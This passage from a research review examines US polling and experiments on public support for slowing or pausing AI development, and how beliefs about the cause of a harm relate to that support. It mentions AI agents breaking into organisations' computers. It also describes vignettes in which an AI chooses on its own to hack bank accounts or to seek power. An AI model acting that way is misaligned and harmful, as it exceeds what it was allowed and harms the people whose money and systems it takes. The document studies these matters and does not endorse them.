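Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the incidents. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) calls the March figure an "11% increase" since April 2025, which probably means 11 percentage points. If so, opinion worsened a lot in the year before the incidents, then stayed about the same while companies were disclosing them.

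But a break-in at a software company hardly affects most people's daily lives, so a question about catastrophe would be a better test. In September, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but a single poll result can't show whether the incidents made them more concerned.

In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the first of these polls in March. If both samples had about 1,300 people, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. The August poll came after OpenAI's July disclosure, so the comparison can't show any immediate reaction to it.

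Anyone who became more worried in September may have been reacting to other news and not to the break-ins. That month a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and 69% of the people polled had been following reports that leading AI firms wanted development to slow.

Opinion also shifts considerably without such incidents. The share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

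### The 2023 AIMS survey

These polls show what people think but not which beliefs are associated with support for restrictions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined that association with the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Between May and July 2023, 1,099 US adults rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

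Three statements were about slowing AI down, such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". Three others were about banning the development of AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentience in AI. Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI down and 4.7 for the bans, slightly above the midpoint of 4. None of the statements mentioned a cost.

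The researchers then tested how well perceived risk and three kinds of trust predicted support. For each predictor, the table shows its simple correlation with support and its standardised coefficient after controlling for the other predictors, demographics and political orientation.

| Predictor | Slowing: correlation | Slowing: coefficient | Bans: correlation | Bans: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
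| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for slowing AI. People whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher were about 0.76 points more supportive. Demographics and politics alone explained only 6–8% of the variance in support. Adding trust raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

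But this measure of perceived risk does not separate the possible causes. The four statements were that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States, and future generations. Someone who fears terrorists armed with AI and someone who fears that AI will turn on its makers would both agree. The survey therefore shows that people who see more danger want more restrictions, but not whether it matters what they think would cause the harm.

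In Bullock and colleagues' data, trust in government has almost no simple correlation with support for AI regulation. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and those kinds of trust go with less support for restrictions. The paper concludes that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but this pattern appears only when the regression compares people who trust companies and AI equally. For a politician who wants to know whether citizens who trust the government support a slowdown, the simple correlation is more relevant, and it suggests that they are no more supportive than anyone else.

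The measure of trust in companies includes a question about whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. Bullock and colleagues list an average of 4.84 for this question, on a scale where 1 is "no", 4 is "not sure" and 7 is "yes". That figure must be a mistake, because their average for the three company questions together implies about 3.4. At 3.4, people leaned towards thinking that the creators would not stay in control.

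Believing that AI can be controlled may raise or lower a person's support for regulation, depending on who she thinks has control. If she thinks companies can control their own systems, she sees less danger and less need for regulation, but if she thinks governments can control the companies, she sees regulation as more likely to work.

### Changes since 2023

The AIMS results on politics may be out of date. They found in 2023 that conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans, and that political orientation made no difference to support for slowing AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on 24–28 September 2026, 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. In the October poll for ABC News, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

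A change of government may be part of the reason. Rutgers University reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. President Trump, a Republican, has since opposed slowing AI and called warnings about it a "hoax". We would expect a change like this if people take their views of a danger from their party.

AI is still much less partisan than climate change. CBS News found that views of AI do not closely follow party lines, and in the AP-NORC poll about 4 in 10 people trusted neither party to handle it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that most Democrats and most Republicans considered it highly important to keep AI under human control.

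### Do people think anyone can stop it?

An inevitability belief is the belief that advanced AI will be built whatever governments or the public do. This is a kind of fatalism, so we might expect people who hold it to see little point in a slowdown.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy organisation that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, reports that a majority of US adults expect somebody to develop superhuman AI. Yet nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The institute presents this as support for regulation despite "perceived inevitability".

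The figures don't establish that believing superhuman AI is inevitable makes no difference to support for a pause. If 55% expect superhuman AI and 64% support a pause, support among those who expect it could be anywhere from 35% to 100%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. To show whether the belief matters, the institute would need to report support separately for people who expect superhuman AI and people who don't.

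People can also expect something without thinking it inevitable. A voter may believe that Congress could easily stop companies from building superhuman AI, but predict that they will build it because she thinks Congress will do nothing. She has a strong reason to support a pause. Pollsters could better measure belief in inevitability by asking whether companies somewhere would still build superhuman AI if the US government, or all major governments, prohibited it.

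The AIMS survey comes closer, with two questions on whether governments have the power to regulate AI development and to enforce the rules effectively. The average answer to each was 4.8, leaning slightly towards yes. Bullock and colleagues combined these with a question about trusting governments, but the correlations and standard deviations they publish are enough to calculate the result for the two questions about power alone. Belief in governments' power correlated at about 0.07 with support for slowing AI and 0.08 with support for bans. With 1,099 people, a correlation needs to be about 0.06 to stand out from chance, so there may be a link, but it is very weak.

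One reason may be that people who think governments are powerless over AI also find it more frightening. Their low e would reduce their support, but their high p would increase it. People may also support a law they expect to fail, either because they want the government to try or because agreeing with a survey statement requires nothing of them.

Two people interviewed about the AP-NORC poll both expected AI to keep advancing, but they reacted differently. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, fears for his job and mentioned the film *Terminator*. He said he had no way to control AI and that "it's going to evolve". Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, thought that AI would keep progressing once it had started, but the speed "doesn't really bother" her. Theusch was describing a lack of personal control, and someone who feels that way could still want the government to act. Opp sounds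 more interested in living with AI than in stopping it.

### How much support is there for slowing down?

More Americans want AI companies to slow down than to stop. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted US companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News reports that very few people want AI stopped completely. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that respondents preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban.

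Common Dreams reports a Data for Progress poll in which more than two thirds of over 1,300 likely voters backed a proposal to pause AI development until safeguards exist and to ban superintelligence. Some of these supporters may have wanted only the pause. A ban on superintelligence is also easier to accept than a ban on AI, because it doesn't take away anything people already use.

Whether this support would survive a real sacrifice depends partly on which costs the pollsters mentioned. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* set careful development against staying ahead of countries like China, whereas *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), from Just Capital, which rates companies' behaviour, asked about slowing or pausing AI so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully.

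| Poll | Sample | Question | Result | Cost mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute poll in Vox, 2023 | 1,001 Americans | Slow down or speed up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up | None |
| Demand Progress, 2025 | 2,000 adults | More oversight or faster progress? | 54% oversight, 23% progress | Slower AI progress |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful or rapid development? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | Falling behind countries like China |
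| Just Capital, August 2026 | 1,000 adults | Pause or slow development? | 72% in favour | None |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | US adults | Strict or minimal regulation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal | Less innovation |
| Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times, September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Would a slowdown be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad | None |
| The same poll | 1,277 adults | Is safety or staying ahead more important? | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead | Losing the lead |
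| AP-NORC poll in Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | None |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Require independent safety standards? | 86% in favour, 9% against | Slower AI development |

Mentioning international competition seems to reduce support for slowing AI development only a little. Among Reuters/Ipsos respondents who took a side on each question, 81% said a slowdown would be good and 76% chose safety over staying ahead of the rest of the world. But respondents may not have seen safety and staying ahead as conflicting goals. CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they also want to slow it down. They might hope that China would slow down too, or might not have thought about how to reconcile the two.

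Just over half of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. For them, slower AI development is a benefit, so their support for safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" is not evidence that they would accept a sacrifice.

Just Capital asked separately about the problems a pause in AI development might cause. Forty percent of the public said the loss of US technological or military dominance would be a major problem. Fewer said so of the difficulty of getting foreign companies to cooperate (35%), competition from Chinese AI (33%), job losses at AI companies and infrastructure builders (30%), and a broader economic downturn (26%). Daily AI users were more likely than the public as a whole to call each of these a major problem (40% said so of a downturn), but they were also more likely to support pausing or slowing AI (78%, compared with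 72% of the public).

This could mean people support a pause even when they know what it might cost. However, the daily users who worried about a downturn may have been the ones who opposed a pause. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which would increase both reported support for a pause and reported concern about its costs. None of the polls in the table included a price, a tax or a number of lost jobs, so they can't show how many people would support a slowdown they had to pay for themselves.

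People also support a pause for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. When Just Capital asked supporters what they most wanted addressed during a pause, 21% named data privacy and security, and 20% named AI safety, loss of control or AI causing harm. Others mentioned accuracy, jobs or relying too much on AI, and 23% named no particular concern. That 20% of supporters is only about 14% of all adults.

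## Whether the findings carry over to AI

Most of the evidence on how causal beliefs affect support for prevention comes from floods, earthquakes, oil spills, climate change and viruses. Anyone who applies it to AI needs an argument for transfer, meaning that a relation found for one danger or population holds for another. The simplest argument has three premises:

1. With other dangers, people are more concerned about a harm, or more willing to support preventing it, when they think humans cause it.
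2. Any catastrophe from AI would have a human cause, because people build the systems.
3. People think about AI in the same way as they think about those other dangers.

If all three are true, people should be more willing to accept costs to prevent an AI catastrophe than to prevent an equally bad natural one.

The first premise covers both concern and support, and the evidence for concern is much stronger. People generally mind a harm more when humans caused it. But when real money was at stake, the results conflicted. Players in the two-person online game became more cautious after learning that humans had caused their loss, while groups of six that had created their own disaster paid no more to prevent it than groups that were given one. Even if the other two premises hold, we can use the argument to predict how worried people will be with more confidence than what they will pay.

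### A cause that almost nobody disputes

The second premise is true, but if nearly everyone accepts it, belief in a human cause can't explain why people disagree about whether to pause AI development.

Suppose half of a population blames humans for some danger and half blames nature, and 60% of the first group but 40% of the second support a tax to prevent it. The belief then accounts for 4% of the variance in support. If 97% blame humans and the gap between the groups is still 20 percentage points, the belief accounts for only about 0.5%. Persuading the remaining 3% that humans are to blame would raise total support by 0.6 percentage points at most.

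A belief that everyone shares may still raise everyone's support. If all the residents of the river town blamed the loggers, as Anna does, each might be willing to pay $150 more for replanting. Researchers could not detect this by surveying the town, because there would be nobody like Ben to compare them with. They could compare AI with a natural danger such as an asteroid, but the two differ in so many other ways that they would learn little about how a danger's cause affects support for preventing it.

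People disagree about which humans are responsible for catastrophic AI risks and whether those humans mean harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies such risks partly by intent (deliberate or accidental) and source (humans, AI or both). For example, an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to build is deliberate and comes from humans. Chin also lists different remedies for deliberate and accidental harm, such as stronger security for misuse and analysis of past failures for accidents. Researchers could vary intent and source in an experiment, much as earlier researchers varied whether oil leaked from a platform or from the seabed.

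### Blaming the system

The third premise is doubtful because people may blame an AI system itself for harm, whereas they don't blame an oil platform. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this with several versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts and people lose money. In one version, the user orders the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user only asks it to make money and the AI chooses to hack. In a third, the AI decides by itself to seek power and steals money to get it. About 160 British and American participants each read one version and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

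| Version of the story | User as a cause | AI as a cause | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants mostly blamed the AI once it had chosen the method. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference, although a system that seeks power is much closer to what people worried about human extinction fear.

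Participants still blamed the AI somewhat less than a human who did the same thing. Another group read a story with the roles reversed, in which an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack. They gave the person an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice.

If people pay to stop man-made harm because they are angry at a culprit, the outrage effect could be weaker when the culprit is an AI. *For Me or Against Me?*, a study of reactions to unfavourable decisions, cites research in which people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a human was. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* describes research in which sexist hiring decisions caused less anger when an AI made them. But the evidence is mixed. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) cites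 studies in which people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several, or forgave humans but not machines for the same action. The size of the outrage effect for oil spills is therefore a poor guide to its size for AI.

Anger at an AI may also lead people to support different measures than anger at a company would, because courts can't usefully fine an AI.

People who blame an AI might blame its developer less. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public desire to punish AI, lists this as an open question. Carro and Lagnado's fourth study offers some evidence. They added to the scenario the company that developed the AI, which had either skipped safety tests or discovered in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants considered the company a major cause in both cases. Mentioning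 the company reduced the ratings of the user but had little effect on those of the AI.

Participants also gave the company similar ratings for cause and blame whether the AI had followed orders or chosen to hack by itself. This suggests that people can blame an AI without blaming its developer any less. However, the company ignored its tests when the AI followed orders and skipped them when the AI chose to hack. If participants thought one of these was worse, that could have hidden an effect of the AI's independence.

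Ratings of a cause also depend on how many possible causes a story contains. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, the user's average rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although the user did the same thing in both versions. Pollsters who ask whether people fear humans or AI agents may get quite different answers if they add companies and foreign governments as options.

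Some critics worry that human-like descriptions of AI shift responsibility away from people. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), such descriptions may obscure the human decisions behind a system's development and use. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on 718 Americans, who read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to how participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. Human-like wording may have more effect on people who read it every day for years.

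### What people would lose

An earthquake has no benefits, so preventing the damage costs people only the price of stronger buildings. Slowing AI could also delay better medicines or software that saves people hours of work. These lost benefits are part of c in the formula p × L × e + m − c. AI resembles fossil fuels more than earthquakes in this respect, so research on climate policy may be the better guide.

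*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) suggests that benefits matter a lot to how people judge AI. For the study, 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated a range of AI topics. Among the public, a topic's perceived benefit had a coefficient of 0.71 on its overall value, and its perceived risk had one of −0.50. The experts gave benefits slightly more weight than the public did. But these coefficients compare topics, not people, so they don't show that people who benefit more from AI are more opposed to restricting it. In the August 2026 poll by Just Capital, daily users of AI were slightly more likely than the public as a whole to support pausing or slowing it.

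The possible loss may also be so large that AI's benefits hardly matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much a government that cared only about people's welfare would give up to avoid the risk of extinction from AI. In its model, eliminating a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 70% or more of yearly consumption. This figure already accounts for the benefits, because the calculation starts from what people would consume in a world made rich by safe AI. A $150 effect of anger at a company is trivial by comparison.

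This calculation estimates what would be worth paying, but it doesn't measure what people would be willing to pay. In the research on car safety devices, people offered only about 20% more for three times the protection, so the model probably doesn't describe how most taxpayers would reason.

### A catastrophe without a precedent

In the online game, players became more cautious after losing money, and Italians gave more support to a flood fund after reading about a real flood. There has been no AI catastrophe. AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers, but this is far less serious than mass death, so people have to judge the danger mostly from what others tell them.

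Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They recommend talking about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health instead, and support this with a test of messages on 1,063 respondents. This approach may draw attention to AI, but people who worry about their jobs may support measures that protect jobs and do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

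Warnings of catastrophe seem to make people somewhat more concerned about it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five headlines with short texts about AI's threats to humanity, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Headlines about threats to humanity raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

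Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, it lowered ratings of the severity of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, ratings rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that people become distracted is therefore weak. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out, talk of extinction could still divert funding or regulators' attention.

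These experiments don't isolate the effect of a cause, because a headline about extinction and one about biased software differ in what would go wrong, how many people would suffer, and when. Some of the surveys included a petition and questions about AI policy, but the article gives results only for perceived risks and benefits.

### Nuclear power and genetic modification

Nuclear power and genetically modified food are also plainly man-made, so they are useful for studying what people object to when nobody disputes the human cause. Much of the research builds on work by the psychologist Paul Slovic. As *Mapping acceptance* (2024) explains, Slovic used factor analysis, which finds ratings that tend to rise and fall together, to identify two dimensions in how people perceive risks.

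*Operational Research* (2023), a review that covers risk perception, lists the features of "dread risk" and "unknown risk", and human causation is not among them. Dread risk is associated with a lack of control, deaths, the potential for catastrophe, an unfair distribution of the danger and a danger that grows over time. Unknown risk is associated with hazards that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science, and whose effects are delayed.

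The table applies some of these characteristics to AI and adds two rows on past disasters and benefits. The entries are plausible descriptions, not survey ratings.

| | Nuclear power | Genetically modified food | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for catastrophe | A reactor accident could affect a whole region | Hard to picture | Extinction, according to some experts |
| Personal control over exposure | Little for people who live near a reactor | Shoppers can avoid it if it has a label | People can avoid chatbots but not what others do with AI |
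| Invisible or delayed harm | Radiation is invisible, and cancer takes years to develop | Any harm to health might take years to notice | A system might pass its tests and fail later |
| Past disaster | Chernobyl and Fukushima | None on that scale | None |
| Benefits the user notices | Few, since the electricity is the same | Few, since the food is much the same | Many, for people who use AI at work |

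Dread could explain why Siegrist and Sütterlin's participants judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power. If so, people may also fear AI for reasons that have little to do with who is to blame.

Someone who can't protect herself from a reactor accident may still be sure that the government could close the reactor, so she has reason to be afraid and to think a law would help. Slovic's finding that a lack of control goes with more dread may therefore be compatible with the control view, in which fatalism about a danger goes with less support for preventing it. If the same is true of AI, support for strict rules should be highest among people who feel personally powerless but think governments could prevent the harm.

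Neither nuclear power nor genetically modified food is a good guide to how much people will give up to prevent an AI catastrophe. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, which shows that a democracy can abandon a man-made source of danger at considerable cost, but it decided to do so after accidents in other countries. Many Europeans opposed genetically modified food without any such disaster, but they lost little by avoiding it, because they could buy ordinary food instead. With AI, people would have to give up some of the benefits of a technology that many of them use every day, to prevent something that has never happened.

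### Chosen or inevitable

Someone who thinks the findings carry over to AI could accept most of these objections and replace the distinction between human and natural causes with one between chosen and inevitable causes. Everyone agrees that humans build AI, but some think a few companies and governments could still choose to build it differently or not at all, while others think competition will produce advanced AI whatever anyone decides.

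Findings about control should carry over better than findings about outrage. The outrage effect depends on whom people blame and how angry they are, and both may change when the apparent culprit is a machine. Response efficacy, the belief that an action would work, matters because people don't like paying for things that don't work. Doubts about whether action would help were associated with less support for flood protection, climate policy and precautions against COVID-19, which have little else in common.

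*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* provides some direct evidence on AI. It describes Johanna's experiment with 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at Oxford. A control group read nothing about AI, and the others read a frightening article, a hopeful one or a mixture of the two. All three articles said that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control, but the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce the risk.

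The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% considered the risk to humanity's existence extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. Johanna's analysis suggests that the hopeful article worked partly because its readers thought regulation would be more effective. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt more hopeful were less supportive of the pause.

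In the formula, fear raises p × L and confidence in regulation raises e. People may be harder to persuade that an agency will work than that a pause will, because an agency can be slow or too friendly to the companies it regulates. But the researcher assigned only the articles, not the feelings or beliefs, so people who already favoured regulation may have said it would work for that reason. She also warns that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

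Frightening texts may reduce confidence in some remedies. Hou and colleagues had a separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, these people were less confident that testing can make AI safe, and the data were about 37 times as likely if their confidence had changed as if it had not. Their views on how responsible users and developers are for harm stayed much the same. But the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, and compared people only with their own earlier answers, so some of the drop may have come from the questions. If the drop is real, these articles could make people more willing to support a ban but less willing to pay for safety tests.

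Replacing "natural" with "inevitable" has two problems. First, the evidence on AI is thin. In the 2023 AIMS survey, people who thought governments had the power to regulate AI were barely more likely than others to support slowing it down. Second, "chosen" combines control with blame. If executives chose to take a risk, they could have avoided it, and they are also at fault. A person who learns that the danger was chosen may support a law for either reason. To separate the two reasons, researchers would need to describe a danger that nobody could have foreseen but that engineers can now fix.

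### What the AI experiments measured

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people chose between pairs of proposed rules. The rules varied in their aim (protecting people from AI harms or promoting innovation), who had developed them (government authorities or technology firms), and where they applied (nationally or internationally). The cause of the harm didn't vary, and respondents who preferred safety to innovation couldn't know how much innovation they would lose.

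| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Cost to the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and Lagnado | Who chose the goal and the method | Cause, blame and whether the harm was foreseeable | None |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like wording | Responsibility and general views of AI | None |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about different risks and benefits | Perceived capability, likelihood and impact | None |
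| Johanna | Fearful, hopeful or mixed articles | Perceived risk and support for regulation or a pause | None stated |
| *Governing Artificial Intelligence* | Purpose, developer and level of rules | Choice between proposals | Possibly less innovation, amount not stated |

Carro and Lagnado come closest to varying only the cause of an AI harm, but they didn't ask about policy. The experiments with policy questions kept the causes the same or didn't mention them. None of the five measured what people would pay. It is therefore unknown whether someone who reads about a careless company would accept higher costs than someone who reads about a criminal or an AI acting by itself.

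### Reweighting results from other dangers

Researchers who lack a direct test can sometimes adjust results from elsewhere. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out when this is justified. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if researchers can calculate its size in a new population by combining experiments in the original population with observational data from the new one.

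Their first example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures how well a treatment works at each age. New Yorkers in the example are older on average, so the overall result from Los Angeles would be misleading. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, researchers can take the result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

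Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the star marks New York. The term do(x) means that the researchers assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it. The sum runs over all age groups.

Researchers could use the same method to study dangers. For example, they could tell half of the participants that a recent explosion at a chemical plant happened because of the company's carelessness, and the other half that it came from a fault nobody could have foreseen, then ask everyone about a tax to prevent such explosions.

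| Opinion about the danger | Support after reading about the fault | Support after reading about carelessness | Effect of carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Not controllable | 30% | 32% | 2 points |

If 80% of people think chemical explosions are controllable, and carelessness raises support by 12 points among them and 2 points among everyone else, the average effect is 0.80 × 12 + 0.20 × 2, or 10 points. If only 40% think an AI catastrophe is controllable, the predicted effect for AI is 0.40 × 12 + 0.60 × 2, or 6 points. Applying the 10-point effect to AI without this adjustment would overestimate the predicted effect by two thirds.

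The prediction holds only if the effect within each group is the same for AI as for chemical plants. Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions explicit with "selection diagrams", which show how the variables affect one another and mark each one whose causes might work differently in the new setting. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its causes work the same way in both settings. That assumption would be hard to defend for support for the tax, because people may blame the AI system instead of the company, or may not want to lose the benefits of AI. If carelessness raises support by only 6 points among those who see an AI catastrophe as controllable, the total effect is 3.6 points instead of the predicted 6.

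Researchers also have to measure the right characteristic. In another example, Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skills, which don't affect how well the treatment works but tend to vary with age. The Los Angeles result needs adjustment if New Yorkers score differently because they are older, but not if the only reason is that they learn languages earlier. Researchers can't tell which is true from the scores alone. An answer about controllability could mislead them in a similar way, because a man who calls both chemical plants and AI controllable may be thinking of control by inspectors for the plants but by the companies themselves for AI.

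A third difficulty is that the information may change the characteristic itself. Reading about carelessness may convince some people that the danger is controllable, much as reading about badly designed buildings made people in Wellington think earthquake damage was more preventable. Suppose the share who see an AI catastrophe as controllable rises from 40% to 50%. Based on the support figures in the table, total support would rise from 38% to 47%, or 9 points instead of 6. To predict this effect correctly, researchers need to know the share after people have read the information, and to assume that those who have just changed their minds respond like those who already saw the danger as controllable.

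*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) provides a procedure for deciding whether the similarities shown in any such diagram are enough for findings to transfer. But researchers have to supply the diagram, and too little is known about how people think about AI to draw one with confidence. If every variable might work differently, the old experiments don't help, and researchers have to run new ones about AI.

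Reweighting also can't estimate an outcome that nobody measured. Most of the experiments on pollution and oil spills recorded what people said they would pay or how bad they thought the harm was. Even a perfect adjustment would predict only what people would say about AI, not whether they would accept the cost of prevention.
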